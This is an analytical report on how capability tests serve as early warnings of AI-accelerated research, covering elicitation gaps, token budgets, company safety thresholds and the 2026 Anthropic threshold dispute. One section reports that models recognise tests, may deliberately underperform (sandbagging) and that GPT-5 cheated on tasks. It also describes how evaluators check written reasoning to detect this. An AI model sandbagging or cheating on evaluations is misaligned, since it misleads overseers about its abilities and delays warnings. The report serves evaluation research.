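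Other evidence suggests that time horizons exaggerate what models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports from its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. This would be a reason to set a test trigger higher, whereas Anthropic's experience is a reason to set it lower. Naam's argument and Anthropic's experience can be consistent if AI speeds up research mainly by doing many short pieces of work under supervision. The length of task a model can finish alone would then be a poor guide to when research speeds up, even if evaluators measured it accurately.

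Tests of judgement can give warning too late even though they have room for higher scores. In November 2026, after the speed-up at Anthropic, METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful. Unless Anthropic's unreleased models are far better at designing evaluations, research can double in speed without AI having that skill. A trigger based on that skill might give good notice of research that runs without people, but it would have come too late to warn of the first doubling.

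## How weak elicitation and artificial tasks distort the warning

A capability test triggers a warning when a model's score passes a threshold, so anything that raises or lowers scores changes when the warning comes. Weak elicitation lowers scores, which delays the warning if evaluators get less out of a model than a company's researchers do. The warning comes early when tasks are artificial, because they are tidier and easier than the research they represent and so raise scores.

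### Tools, budgets and repeated attempts

A language model can only produce text on its own. To do research, it needs a scaffold, a program that runs the model's commands, returns the results and shortens the record of the work when it gets too long for the model to read. A scaffold that mishandles an error can make a capable model fail. During practice tasks, METR chooses among several scaffolds, including the commercial agents Claude Code and Codex, and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. METR has a week or two for the whole evaluation, while a company's researchers can spend months fitting their tools to a model.

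Evaluators also limit how many tokens a model may use on each attempt, because tokens cost money. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study for AISI, tested how much these limits matter. It gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI more tokens than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt.

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Extended limit | Gain from extra tokens (points) | Gain from repeated answers (points) |
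|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two software benchmarks are the closest to AI research, and they gained almost nothing from extra tokens because their usual token limits were already generous. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is between one and two problems.

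Letting the model answer repeatedly helped on every benchmark, but part of that gain may be of little practical use. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right, and in half of the attempts they told the model whether each answer was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer in attempts without this feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. An engineer trying to speed up a program can get such feedback by timing it, but a researcher choosing between ten explanations of a strange result has to find the right one without it.

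Token limits matter much more in cybersecurity. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon at 80% success from about two hours to about 14. Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are the tasks that test for a long horizon. One simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

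Newer models also make better use of a large token budget. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the time-horizon trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A token limit that barely lowered one generation's scores can therefore hide much of what the next generation can do. More tokens do not help on every task, though, and newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks.

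Evaluators sometimes get an early version of a model. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview applies to a version from February or March 2026, and Anthropic launched a later one in April. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that AISI found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests, and calls a similar gap in software engineering plausible. METR had not published a time horizon for the launch version at the time.

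### Models that recognise a test

A model could also do badly on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report December* (2026), AI systems are typically aware of being tested and behave better when they are. Better behaviour does not affect measured ability, but METR warned that capable models might also hold back on capability tests. A model that did so could keep its score below a trigger indefinitely.

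A model can selectively hold back on capability tests only if it can recognise them. METR's *Notes* summarises a November 2026 study that used AI agents to explore 36 capability tests and 19 alignment tests, which examine how a model behaves. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. The result does not show that any model underperformed, and a model that recognises a capability test may instead try harder.

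Evaluators can look for deliberate underperformance by reading what a model writes while it works. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming deliberately. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading. GPT-5 is now several generations old. Reviewing a model's written reasoning also works only if that reasoning reveals what the model is doing.

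The same review found many cases of GPT-5 cheating. Cheating has the opposite effect on the warning, because a model that passes without doing the task scores higher than it should. METR's staff check suspicious attempts and correct the scores.

Evaluators with enough access can also train a model on tasks like those in the test and reward it for high scores. If the model had been holding back, its score should rise quickly. This requires tasks that someone can score reliably, so it is less useful for testing research judgement. The training may also teach the model something new, so a higher score does not prove that it had been hiding the ability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examined the assumptions behind both training and prompting and concluded that how well elicitation works is "a messy empirical question".

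### Converting the gap into lost warning

If a time horizon doubles at a steady rate, the elicitation gap has a cost in days:

warning lost = doubling time × log₂(true horizon / measured horizon)

The true horizon is the one that would be measured on the same tasks with the best tools and a sufficient budget. The logarithm is the number of doublings between the measured horizon and the true one, and the measured horizon takes one doubling time to make up each of them. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, the delays are as follows.

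| True horizon / measured horizon | Doublings | Warning lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.3 | 35 days |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 64 days |
| 2 | 1 | 110 days |
| 4 | 2 | 220 days |
| 7 | 2.8 | 309 days |

If the true horizon is twice the measured one, the invented company's test trigger, set at 40 hours, fires when the model can already do 80-hour tasks. The company would then have a little over three months' notice of the twofold acceleration instead of seven.

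The estimated doubling time depends on the tasks used. For models released since 2023, METR estimated 131 days with the set of tasks it introduced in January 2026 and 165 days with the older set. The same twofold gap would therefore delay the warning by 131 or 165 days. A given gap causes a longer delay when progress is slow, because the measured horizon takes longer to catch up. The formula also treats every doubling as an equal step, which Fithian showed is a poor assumption for tasks of two to 30 minutes.

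If the gap is growing, the loss of warning also depends on the trigger's threshold, and is greatest at high thresholds, where the event is most serious. AISI's cybersecurity results put the best models at two hours with the small token limit and 14 hours with the large one, a difference of 2.8 doublings. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months with the small limit. If that pace continues, tests with the small limit will reach 14 hours about 13 months after tests with the large one. The loss is smaller for a two-hour threshold. If the trend with the large limit is 60% steeper, it doubles every 2.9 months, and models would have passed two hours with that limit only about eight months before they did with the small one.

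These losses are probably larger than those in METR's tests of software and research tasks, because METR checks whether each model had enough tokens. But 14 hours may be too low. AISI points out that a score that is still rising when a test ends is only a lower bound.

The same formula converts a confidence interval into dates. METR's interval for the early version of Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, which is 2.7 doublings, or about 296 days. If the horizon was 55 hours, models on a steady trend would have passed 40 hours about 50 days earlier. If it was 8.5 hours, they would pass 40 hours about 246 days later. METR (2026) had already given Claude Opus 4.5 an interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes, or about 384 days, and stressed that the error bars should be taken seriously.

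METR's uncertainty intervals mostly reflect the choice of tasks. They don't cover weak elicitation, which would add more uncertainty, or errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. ErnestScribbler found that METR's method ignores people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for these failures raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, enough to trigger an alarm 39 to 61 days earlier.

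### Tidy tasks and real research

Evaluators need tasks that they can give to any model and score consistently. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear goals and mostly automatic scoring. METR warns that these tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, and that AI agents did worse on its messier tasks.

A test that gives the model a clear goal leaves out part of the work. The instructions might ask the model to cut the running time of a training script. In a company, someone has to notice that the script is slow, decide that it matters more than the other problems that week, and stop when further gains are no longer worth the effort. A model can excel at the test and still need a person to do all of this.

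Tests with automatic scoring tend to exaggerate what models can do in research as a whole, because the tasks that are easiest to score are also the easiest to train on. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot*, the November article from Newsroom America, notes that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right.

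Contamination can raise scores further, because a model that saw a task or its solution in training may pass from memory instead of skill. The size of this effect is hard to measure. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by the equivalent of about 85 days, but a few influential tasks could have caused that drop without any contamination.

Tests also leave out most of what teammates know and do for each other. A researcher investigating why a training run has slowed down may need to hear that a colleague changed the data last week. A self-contained task has to include that fact in its instructions or files. METR's human participants also lack such background, so METR thinks their times probably overestimate how long an expert would take. If staff who know the project would need a third of the time, a 40-hour horizon corresponds to about 13 hours of their work. A trigger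 meant for 40 hours of staff work would then fire 1.6 doublings, or about 174 days, too soon.

Naam found that benchmark horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's own work, which suggests a much larger error. These ratios amount to five doublings or slightly more, so a benchmark trigger would fire roughly a year and a half before models could do work of the same length inside either company. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation implied, which would make the wait even longer. However, he converted his benchmark horizons from capability-index scores, and some of the difference may come from that conversion or from how each company defines a task and a success.

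### Code that passes tests but fails review

Software gives the best evidence on realism because the same code can be checked by automatic tests and reviewed by a person who has to maintain it. In 2025, METR ran an AI agent on a small set of the real tasks from its developer trial. METR reported that the agent's code often passed every test but "very rarely passed manual review".

METR (2026) published a larger comparison in March 2026. It asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 AI-written changes for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects. The AI-written changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and did not know whether a person or an AI had written each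 change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes.

To correct for the reviewers' inconsistency, METR divided each model's score by that 68%. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its corrected score is 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, and the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores. Some of the rejected code was only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or did not fix the problem.

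Scores based on the maintainers' decisions also seemed to improve more slowly than the automatic scores, by about ten percentage points a year. METR considered this weak evidence, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when it included only models that were the best available at their release. If the gap were widening, benchmark triggers would fire earlier and earlier relative to when models can do useful work.

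Weak elicitation may explain part of the gap between passing the benchmark and passing review. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can respond to a reviewer's comments and try again. METR thought that better prompting and elicitation could fix many of the remaining problems. The rejected code therefore shows that a benchmark pass overstated what the agents delivered in one attempt, but it does not show that they were unable to write acceptable code.

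Newer benchmarks are meant to include the reviewer's standard in the score. The coding company Cognition released FrontierCode in June 2026, and *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) presents it as the first benchmark of whether a maintainer would merge a change. In a later version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent works alone on a hard problem from a real project. Its change must then pass hidden tests and meet a maintainer's list of criteria, which cover whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether it follows the project's style and conventions.

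Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it in November 2026, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. That score and METR's results are not on the same scale, since the tasks differ and FrontierCode grades against written criteria while METR used live reviewers. The two METR studies are not directly comparable either, because the human-written changes averaged more than 500 lines in the 2025 tasks and about 17 in the March 2026 sample. Still, a score near 50% on hard problems is difficult to reconcile with code that almost never passes review, so the 2025 finding is probably out of date.

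AI research requires more than good code. A maintainer can check that a training script is correct and tidy without knowing whether the experiment was worth running. Companies can also train their models to meet written criteria, as they do with automatic tests, and FrontierCode scores could then become a worse measure of what maintainers would accept.

### When both errors occur

Weak elicitation and artificial tasks can affect the same test, and they partly cancel. Suppose a government wants notice of the day when models can do 40-hour research tasks inside a company. Let *e* be the true horizon on the test divided by the measured one, and let *r* be the true horizon on the test divided by the horizon on real research. Then

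advance notice = doubling time × (log₂ *r* − log₂ *e*)

If *e* is 2 and *r* is 8, the alarm comes two doublings, or 220 days, before the event. A negative number means the alarm comes after the event.

Correcting only one of the errors can make the estimated date less accurate. If evaluators in this example remove the elicitation gap but keep the same artificial tasks, the alarm comes 330 days early instead of 220, so the government gets a worse estimate even though the evaluators have learned more about the model. The uncertainties also add up. If *e* could be anything from 1 to 4 and *r* anything from 1 to 32, the alarm could come anywhere from 220 days late to 550 days early.

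The right correction depends on what the government fears. The factor *r* matters for research that AI does alone, because the model must handle unclear goals and missing background. It matters less when research accelerates because people supervise AI on many short tasks, as may have happened at Anthropic. A government that had raised its threshold to allow for artificial tasks would have had even less warning of that acceleration.

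### Safety margins

A safety margin lowers the threshold to allow for ability that the test has missed:

test threshold = threshold of concern / margin

The trigger then fires earlier by the doubling time multiplied by log₂ of the margin. With a margin of four, a government concerned about 40-hour tasks would set its trigger at ten hours and gain about 220 days of warning. In 2026 it would have gained more, about nine months, because the published estimates passed ten hours in February and reached 40 only in November.

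Lowering the threshold to offset weak elicitation causes more false alarms. Models pass ten hours on tidy tasks well before they can do a week of real research, so the added margin increases the error from artificial tasks. A government could limit the damage by responding to the low threshold with a light measure, such as ordering a more thorough evaluation, and keeping burdensome safeguards for the higher one.

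A fixed margin can also become too small. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, one recent model's horizon rose sixfold, from about 40 minutes to four hours, when its token limit went from 2.5 million to 50 million. At the frontier the increase was sevenfold, so a margin of six would already have fallen slightly short. Evaluators would need to run at least some tests at several token limits and update the margin as models change. No margin covers deliberate underperformance, because the model's score could be any amount below its real ability.

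Testing at several token limits is expensive. In work with the security company Irregular, AISI found that the cost per success falls at first as the limit rises, because more attempts succeed, and later climbs as attempts that never succeed use more tokens. An evaluator can save money by stopping near the limit where this cost is lowest, but a government looking for danger may have to pay for attempts at higher limits. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs, one recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

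### Outside testers, company tasks and trials with people

Outside testers have less reason than a company to accept a low score. In September 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, without payment. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR based this judgement mainly on a strong result in a task that involved training a small language model quickly, and on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview.

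The arrangement also shows how much outside testers depend on the company. METR used the model through Anthropic's API and relied on Anthropic for information about its use. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The observations date from 23 September but were not published until 9 November, a delay of 47 days, or nearly half a doubling time. A government that received the results directly could avoid the delay, but it would still need to know whether the testers' tools were as good as those of the company's staff.

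Tests built from a company's own work would reduce the error from artificial tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a small trial in which Epoch AI tested six models on its own work. An AI company could do the same with research tasks, but it could choose ones on which its models look weak. An outside evaluator could instead draw the tasks at random from the company's records. Anthropic has already taken about 15,000 tasks from its records to measure how much AI contributes, so finding enough tasks should not be the main obstacle.

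Test tasks taken from a company's past research have their own drawbacks. The company may have trained the model on code that contains the solution. If the original researcher used an earlier model, the time she took doesn't show how long the task takes a person working without one. The tasks are also confidential, so a second evaluator may not be able to repeat the test. Scores can also change from one year to the next because the company's research has changed.

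Trials with people measure uplift directly, without assuming how time horizons relate to research. But when METR tried to compare developers with and without AI, many would no longer work without it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by giving everyone an AI model. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast.

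Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether uplift on the task is growing, even once people no longer know how to work without AI. Counting active human time also helps with a problem from METR's earlier trials, in which developers ran several agents at once, making the time spent on any one task hard to define. The trial does not measure the total uplift from AI, because no group worked without it. To measure that, evaluators would need the more expensive comparison that Chan and colleagues proposed, which includes people working without AI.

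METR's pilot also used a single task with a clear goal and a score based on timing, so it is artificial in much the same way as the tests it might replace. If the next model were no better at speeding up scripts but much better at choosing which experiments to run, the trial would show no extra uplift.

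## Company thresholds and the 2026 dispute over whether one was crossed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all written thresholds for AI research automation into their safety frameworks. The most serious thresholds describe situations, such as AI progress at twice its previous pace, rather than test scores or shares of work. The company must judge from tests, usage figures and staff surveys whether the situation has arrived. Anthropic's judgement became a public dispute. The company concluded in February, April and August 2026 that it had not reached its threshold, and on 10 November it told investors that it had.

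### Three definitions of the danger point

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in its version of 15 April 2025, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI accepts either of two signs of that:

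- a leading indicator, "a superhuman research-scientist agent"
- a lagging indicator, a new generation of model "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustained for several months

OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3, sped up to four weeks, as an example of a generation. At the High level, OpenAI must tighten its security. At the Critical level, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

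The leading indicator is an ability and the lagging one is a measured speed, so neither measures how much OpenAI's staff use AI. The lagging indicator is also slow to trigger. If "several months" means three, a company working at five times its 2024 pace would make what used to be 15 months of progress before meeting it. The High level is closer to being reached and harder to check, because OpenAI would have to know how its researchers would perform today with 2024 tools. METR struggled to find developers willing to do that kind of comparison.

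*Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a LessWrong post, objects that both Critical indicators are triggered too late. The leading indicator requires a model that already does research better than the best people. The post proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, with an independent body making the decision. That is about eight times GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one working week, so at the recent pace public models would reach it in about eleven months, if METR has tasks long enough to measure it. This would give outsiders a definite threshold to check. But it would not have been crossed in 2026, when METR judged that Anthropic had doubled its pace, so it is better suited to deciding when to stop than to warning early of acceleration.

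Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in its present version, 3.4, on 8 July 2026. Anthropic heads its list "Capability or usage threshold", but the entry for AI research contains no usage figure. The company treats the threshold as met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. In the second, AI progress undergoes "dramatic acceleration", which has four conditions:

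1. Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities.
2. The rate is double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen, over at least three model generations, without such help.
3. Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute.
4. If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

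In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means achieving two years of growth in one, which requires 81-fold growth (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

The word "expects" in the first condition allows the company to act on a forecast, which matters because a doubling can take eight months or more to show up in a capability index. The second condition makes the threshold harder to meet, because an unusually fast period in the past raises the level required. The word "plausibly" in the third condition makes the threshold easier to meet.

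Crossing a threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop development. The company plans ambitious security research, tests of its models' alignment and its safeguards, and an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for threats. It also plans to publish risk reports with at least one outside reviewer. Stricter measures, such as preventing even the chief executive from misusing the models, appear only as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does commit to delaying development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, a condition that a company with strong rivals would seldom meet.

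The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also separates speed from ability. A model reaches the first level when its use has accelerated AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. It reaches the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds on its tests, which a model should cross before it reaches either level. Crossing one should prompt a closer assessment but does not establish that the model has reached the level.

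| Framework | Speed | Ability | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Five times the 2024 pace for several months | Superhuman research-scientist agent | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Twice the baseline pace, observed or expected | Replacement for all research staff | Security, monitoring, reviewed risk reports |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Substantially above historical rates | Replacement for any AI research team | Stronger security |

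A twofold acceleration caused mostly by AI could meet Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's, but it would be well short of OpenAI's Critical level.

### The February report and METR's objections

Anthropic began 2026 with an older threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. Anthropic (2026) added that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company had already reported the previous November that its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation.

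Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, argued more broadly that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. It found that the survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 15 people, for example, one answer would be almost 7% of the total.

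METR's other main objection, which did not depend on the survey, was that Anthropic had neglected the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. By October, METR judged that Anthropic's pace had doubled, while the company still had no model close to replacing its research staff.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone, but was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model was automating a key field. The lack of public reports is weak evidence about AI research, since companies keep much of that research secret. METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, and asked Anthropic to report evidence that could give earlier warning. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR prepared a second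 review that anticipated the changes.

By then Anthropic had also changed the threshold. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February, described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress, and said the edit did not significantly change the policy.

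The distinction became important within days, when Anthropic published the March poll in which staff estimated that they were about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. That answer would have put the company well past a doubling of productivity, but Anthropic could argue that progress had not yet doubled. The timing was convenient for Anthropic, but the progress reading it chose is the better one for a warning about AI progress, because researchers who work faster may still have to wait for compute.

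Another question was whether a jump in capability counted if it came from a larger model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* speculated that Anthropic had trained Mythos with about 10²⁷ operations, which it said was roughly in line with the industry's longer trend in training compute but might be above Anthropic's own. An acceleration that came entirely from extra compute would not meet the threshold, however large. METR later found that compute growth did not explain Anthropic's faster pace, which weakened this explanation considerably, though only for the period METR examined.

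### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August. The report ran to 186 pages and covered February to July, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on its security implications. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", but the news site SiliconANGLE quotes it as "less confident in this assessment" than before. Its confidence fell because its best tests of the relevant abilities had saturated.

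In the public version of its report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models had become a key factor in keeping progress fast through July. The report also discussed an internal model that outsiders could not try, which Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes as apparently more powerful than Mythos.

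The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

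Both descriptions are accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but the 1.5% gap is tiny compared with the uncertainty. If the July figure was proportionally as uncertain as METR's later estimate from benchmark scores, which had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, there was about a 46% chance that the true acceleration was above two. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but evidently not enough for the company to dismiss the possibility in private. The public wording was therefore misleading about how sure Anthropic was, although it was defensible as a central estimate.

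Staying below the threshold affected whether outside review was compulsory. Under the policy, a heavily redacted risk report must go to an outside reviewer if it covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Otherwise, review is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests it. The trust gained that power in April, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the trust had not used it when the August report came out. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who runs the policy, make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate.

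Anthropic gave METR the private report anyway, along with much other internal data, and the public would not otherwise have learned of the 1.97 figure. The August report also disclosed more than some critics had expected. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that his initial scepticism of such reports had been wrong, because Anthropic was revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have withheld.

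### Whether Anthropic had crossed it

In its review, published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

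Cotra went further the next day, concluding from METR's companion assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. She pointed out that METR had found that progress was about twice as fast as before and that AI automation was probably the main reason it remained so. This was her own opinion, and she had not seen the redacted evidence.

Cotra's and METR's conclusions are compatible because they concern different dates. METR reviewed models from mid-July, whereas Cotra relied on an assessment of Anthropic's pace in October. Anthropic could have been just short of a doubling in July and past it three months later.

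The baseline is the part of her conclusion most open to challenge. METR's baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, may have been an unusually slow stretch for Anthropic, and the policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended stretch Anthropic achieved without much help from AI. If an earlier stretch of three model generations was 20% faster than METR's baseline, the 1.9-fold rise in benchmark progress falls to about 1.6-fold (1.9/1.2). Anthropic has not published the figures needed to settle whether it had a faster stretch.

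AI's share of the acceleration is less of an obstacle. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and calculates that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is the twofold pace divided by the 1.2-fold pace expected without AI. The policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling, and 80% meets that requirement. The 1.7 figure would fall short if the policy required AI to double the pace by itself.

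Anthropic's own position shifted during these weeks, and most of the evidence for that comes from documents it prepared for investors. The company was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, as Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press. A company that hides a known risk from investors can face lawsuits, which gave Anthropic a reason for candour that a voluntary risk report does not provide. Zinner compares three versions of the filing:

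- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred once, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold.
- On 10 November, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold.

Anthropic based the last determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the card covered one model, while the filing covered the direction of the company's research as a whole, and the policy explicitly allows a determination based on what Anthropic expects.

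Anthropic's determination therefore confirmed that the threshold was close enough for the company to forecast crossing it, but not that METR's suspicion about July was correct or that Cotra was right about October. Outsiders cannot check the forecast because Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. He also found no separate announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

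Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who serves as its responsible scaling officer, replied publicly to METR. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster too.

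The second reason deserves some weight, because if Anthropic published exactly how it had doubled its pace, competitors might copy the method, and the warning would add to the acceleration. But the argument is stronger for training methods than for a single summary figure such as 1.97, from which a rival could learn very little about how to reproduce the result. Anthropic can also fairly point out that METR agreed with it about the danger. Meeting an early warning threshold does not mean that a catastrophe is near. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called on the whole industry in September to improve its models more slowly.

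The most useful part of Anthropic's account is its admission that it noticed an acceleration only afterwards, even though it has every usage log and test score that a government might ask for and knows about its own models months in advance. It explained in the filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". According to Zinner, by the time a benchmark trend speeds up, the research behind the models being tested is already finished.

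### Which indicators moved first

Anthropic has published enough to put its indicators in chronological order, although the dates are approximate. Several of the changes were gradual, so the table gives the month by which each had happened.

| Indicator | Change | When it changed | When outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | Staff use Claude in about 60% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier | By August 2025 | December 2025 |
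| Benchmark slope | Anthropic's capability index begins rising about twice as fast | Around October 2025 | April 2026 (a rise); 5 November 2026 (METR's estimate) |
| Tests | Anthropic's AI research tests are all close to saturation | By November 2025 | November 2025 |
| Staff estimates | Heavy users report a median uplift of twofold | By November 2025 | November 2025 |
| Usage | AI writes 70% to 90% of code, up from low single digits before February 2025 | By January 2026 | January 2026 |
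| Tests | Time horizon of the newest public Claude model reaches about 12 hours, up from 5 | February 2026 | February 2026 |
| Staff estimates | Technical staff estimate a fourfold uplift | March 2026 | April 2026 |
| Internal estimate | One leading indicator implies an acceleration of 1.97 | By 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
| Usage | AI leads 26% of research and development, up from under 1% in February | August 2026 | 17 September 2026 |
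| Staff estimates | Staff estimate a 12-fold uplift | October 2026 | 5 November 2026 |

The rule that tests lead and usage lags fits only part of this record. Tests probably moved before the benchmark slope, since they were unlikely to be near saturation in November without having risen for some time. But two of the usage measures also moved early. Staff more than doubled their use of Claude in the year to August 2025, before the index turned upwards, and most of the rise in AI-written code came during 2025. Among the usage measures, only the share of work that AI leads clearly rose after the index turned upwards.

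Even the AI-led share may not have lagged the event that matters, AI becoming the main cause of the faster pace. METR did not say in which month that happened. The share rose before or alongside the change if it came in the summer of 2026, but after it if it came in January.

The benchmark slope poses another problem for the rule because it comes from test scores, which show an ability early but an acceleration late. Mowshowitz describes how slowly the published estimate emerged. In late September, Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. It later gave about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model, and METR reported about 1.9 in November.

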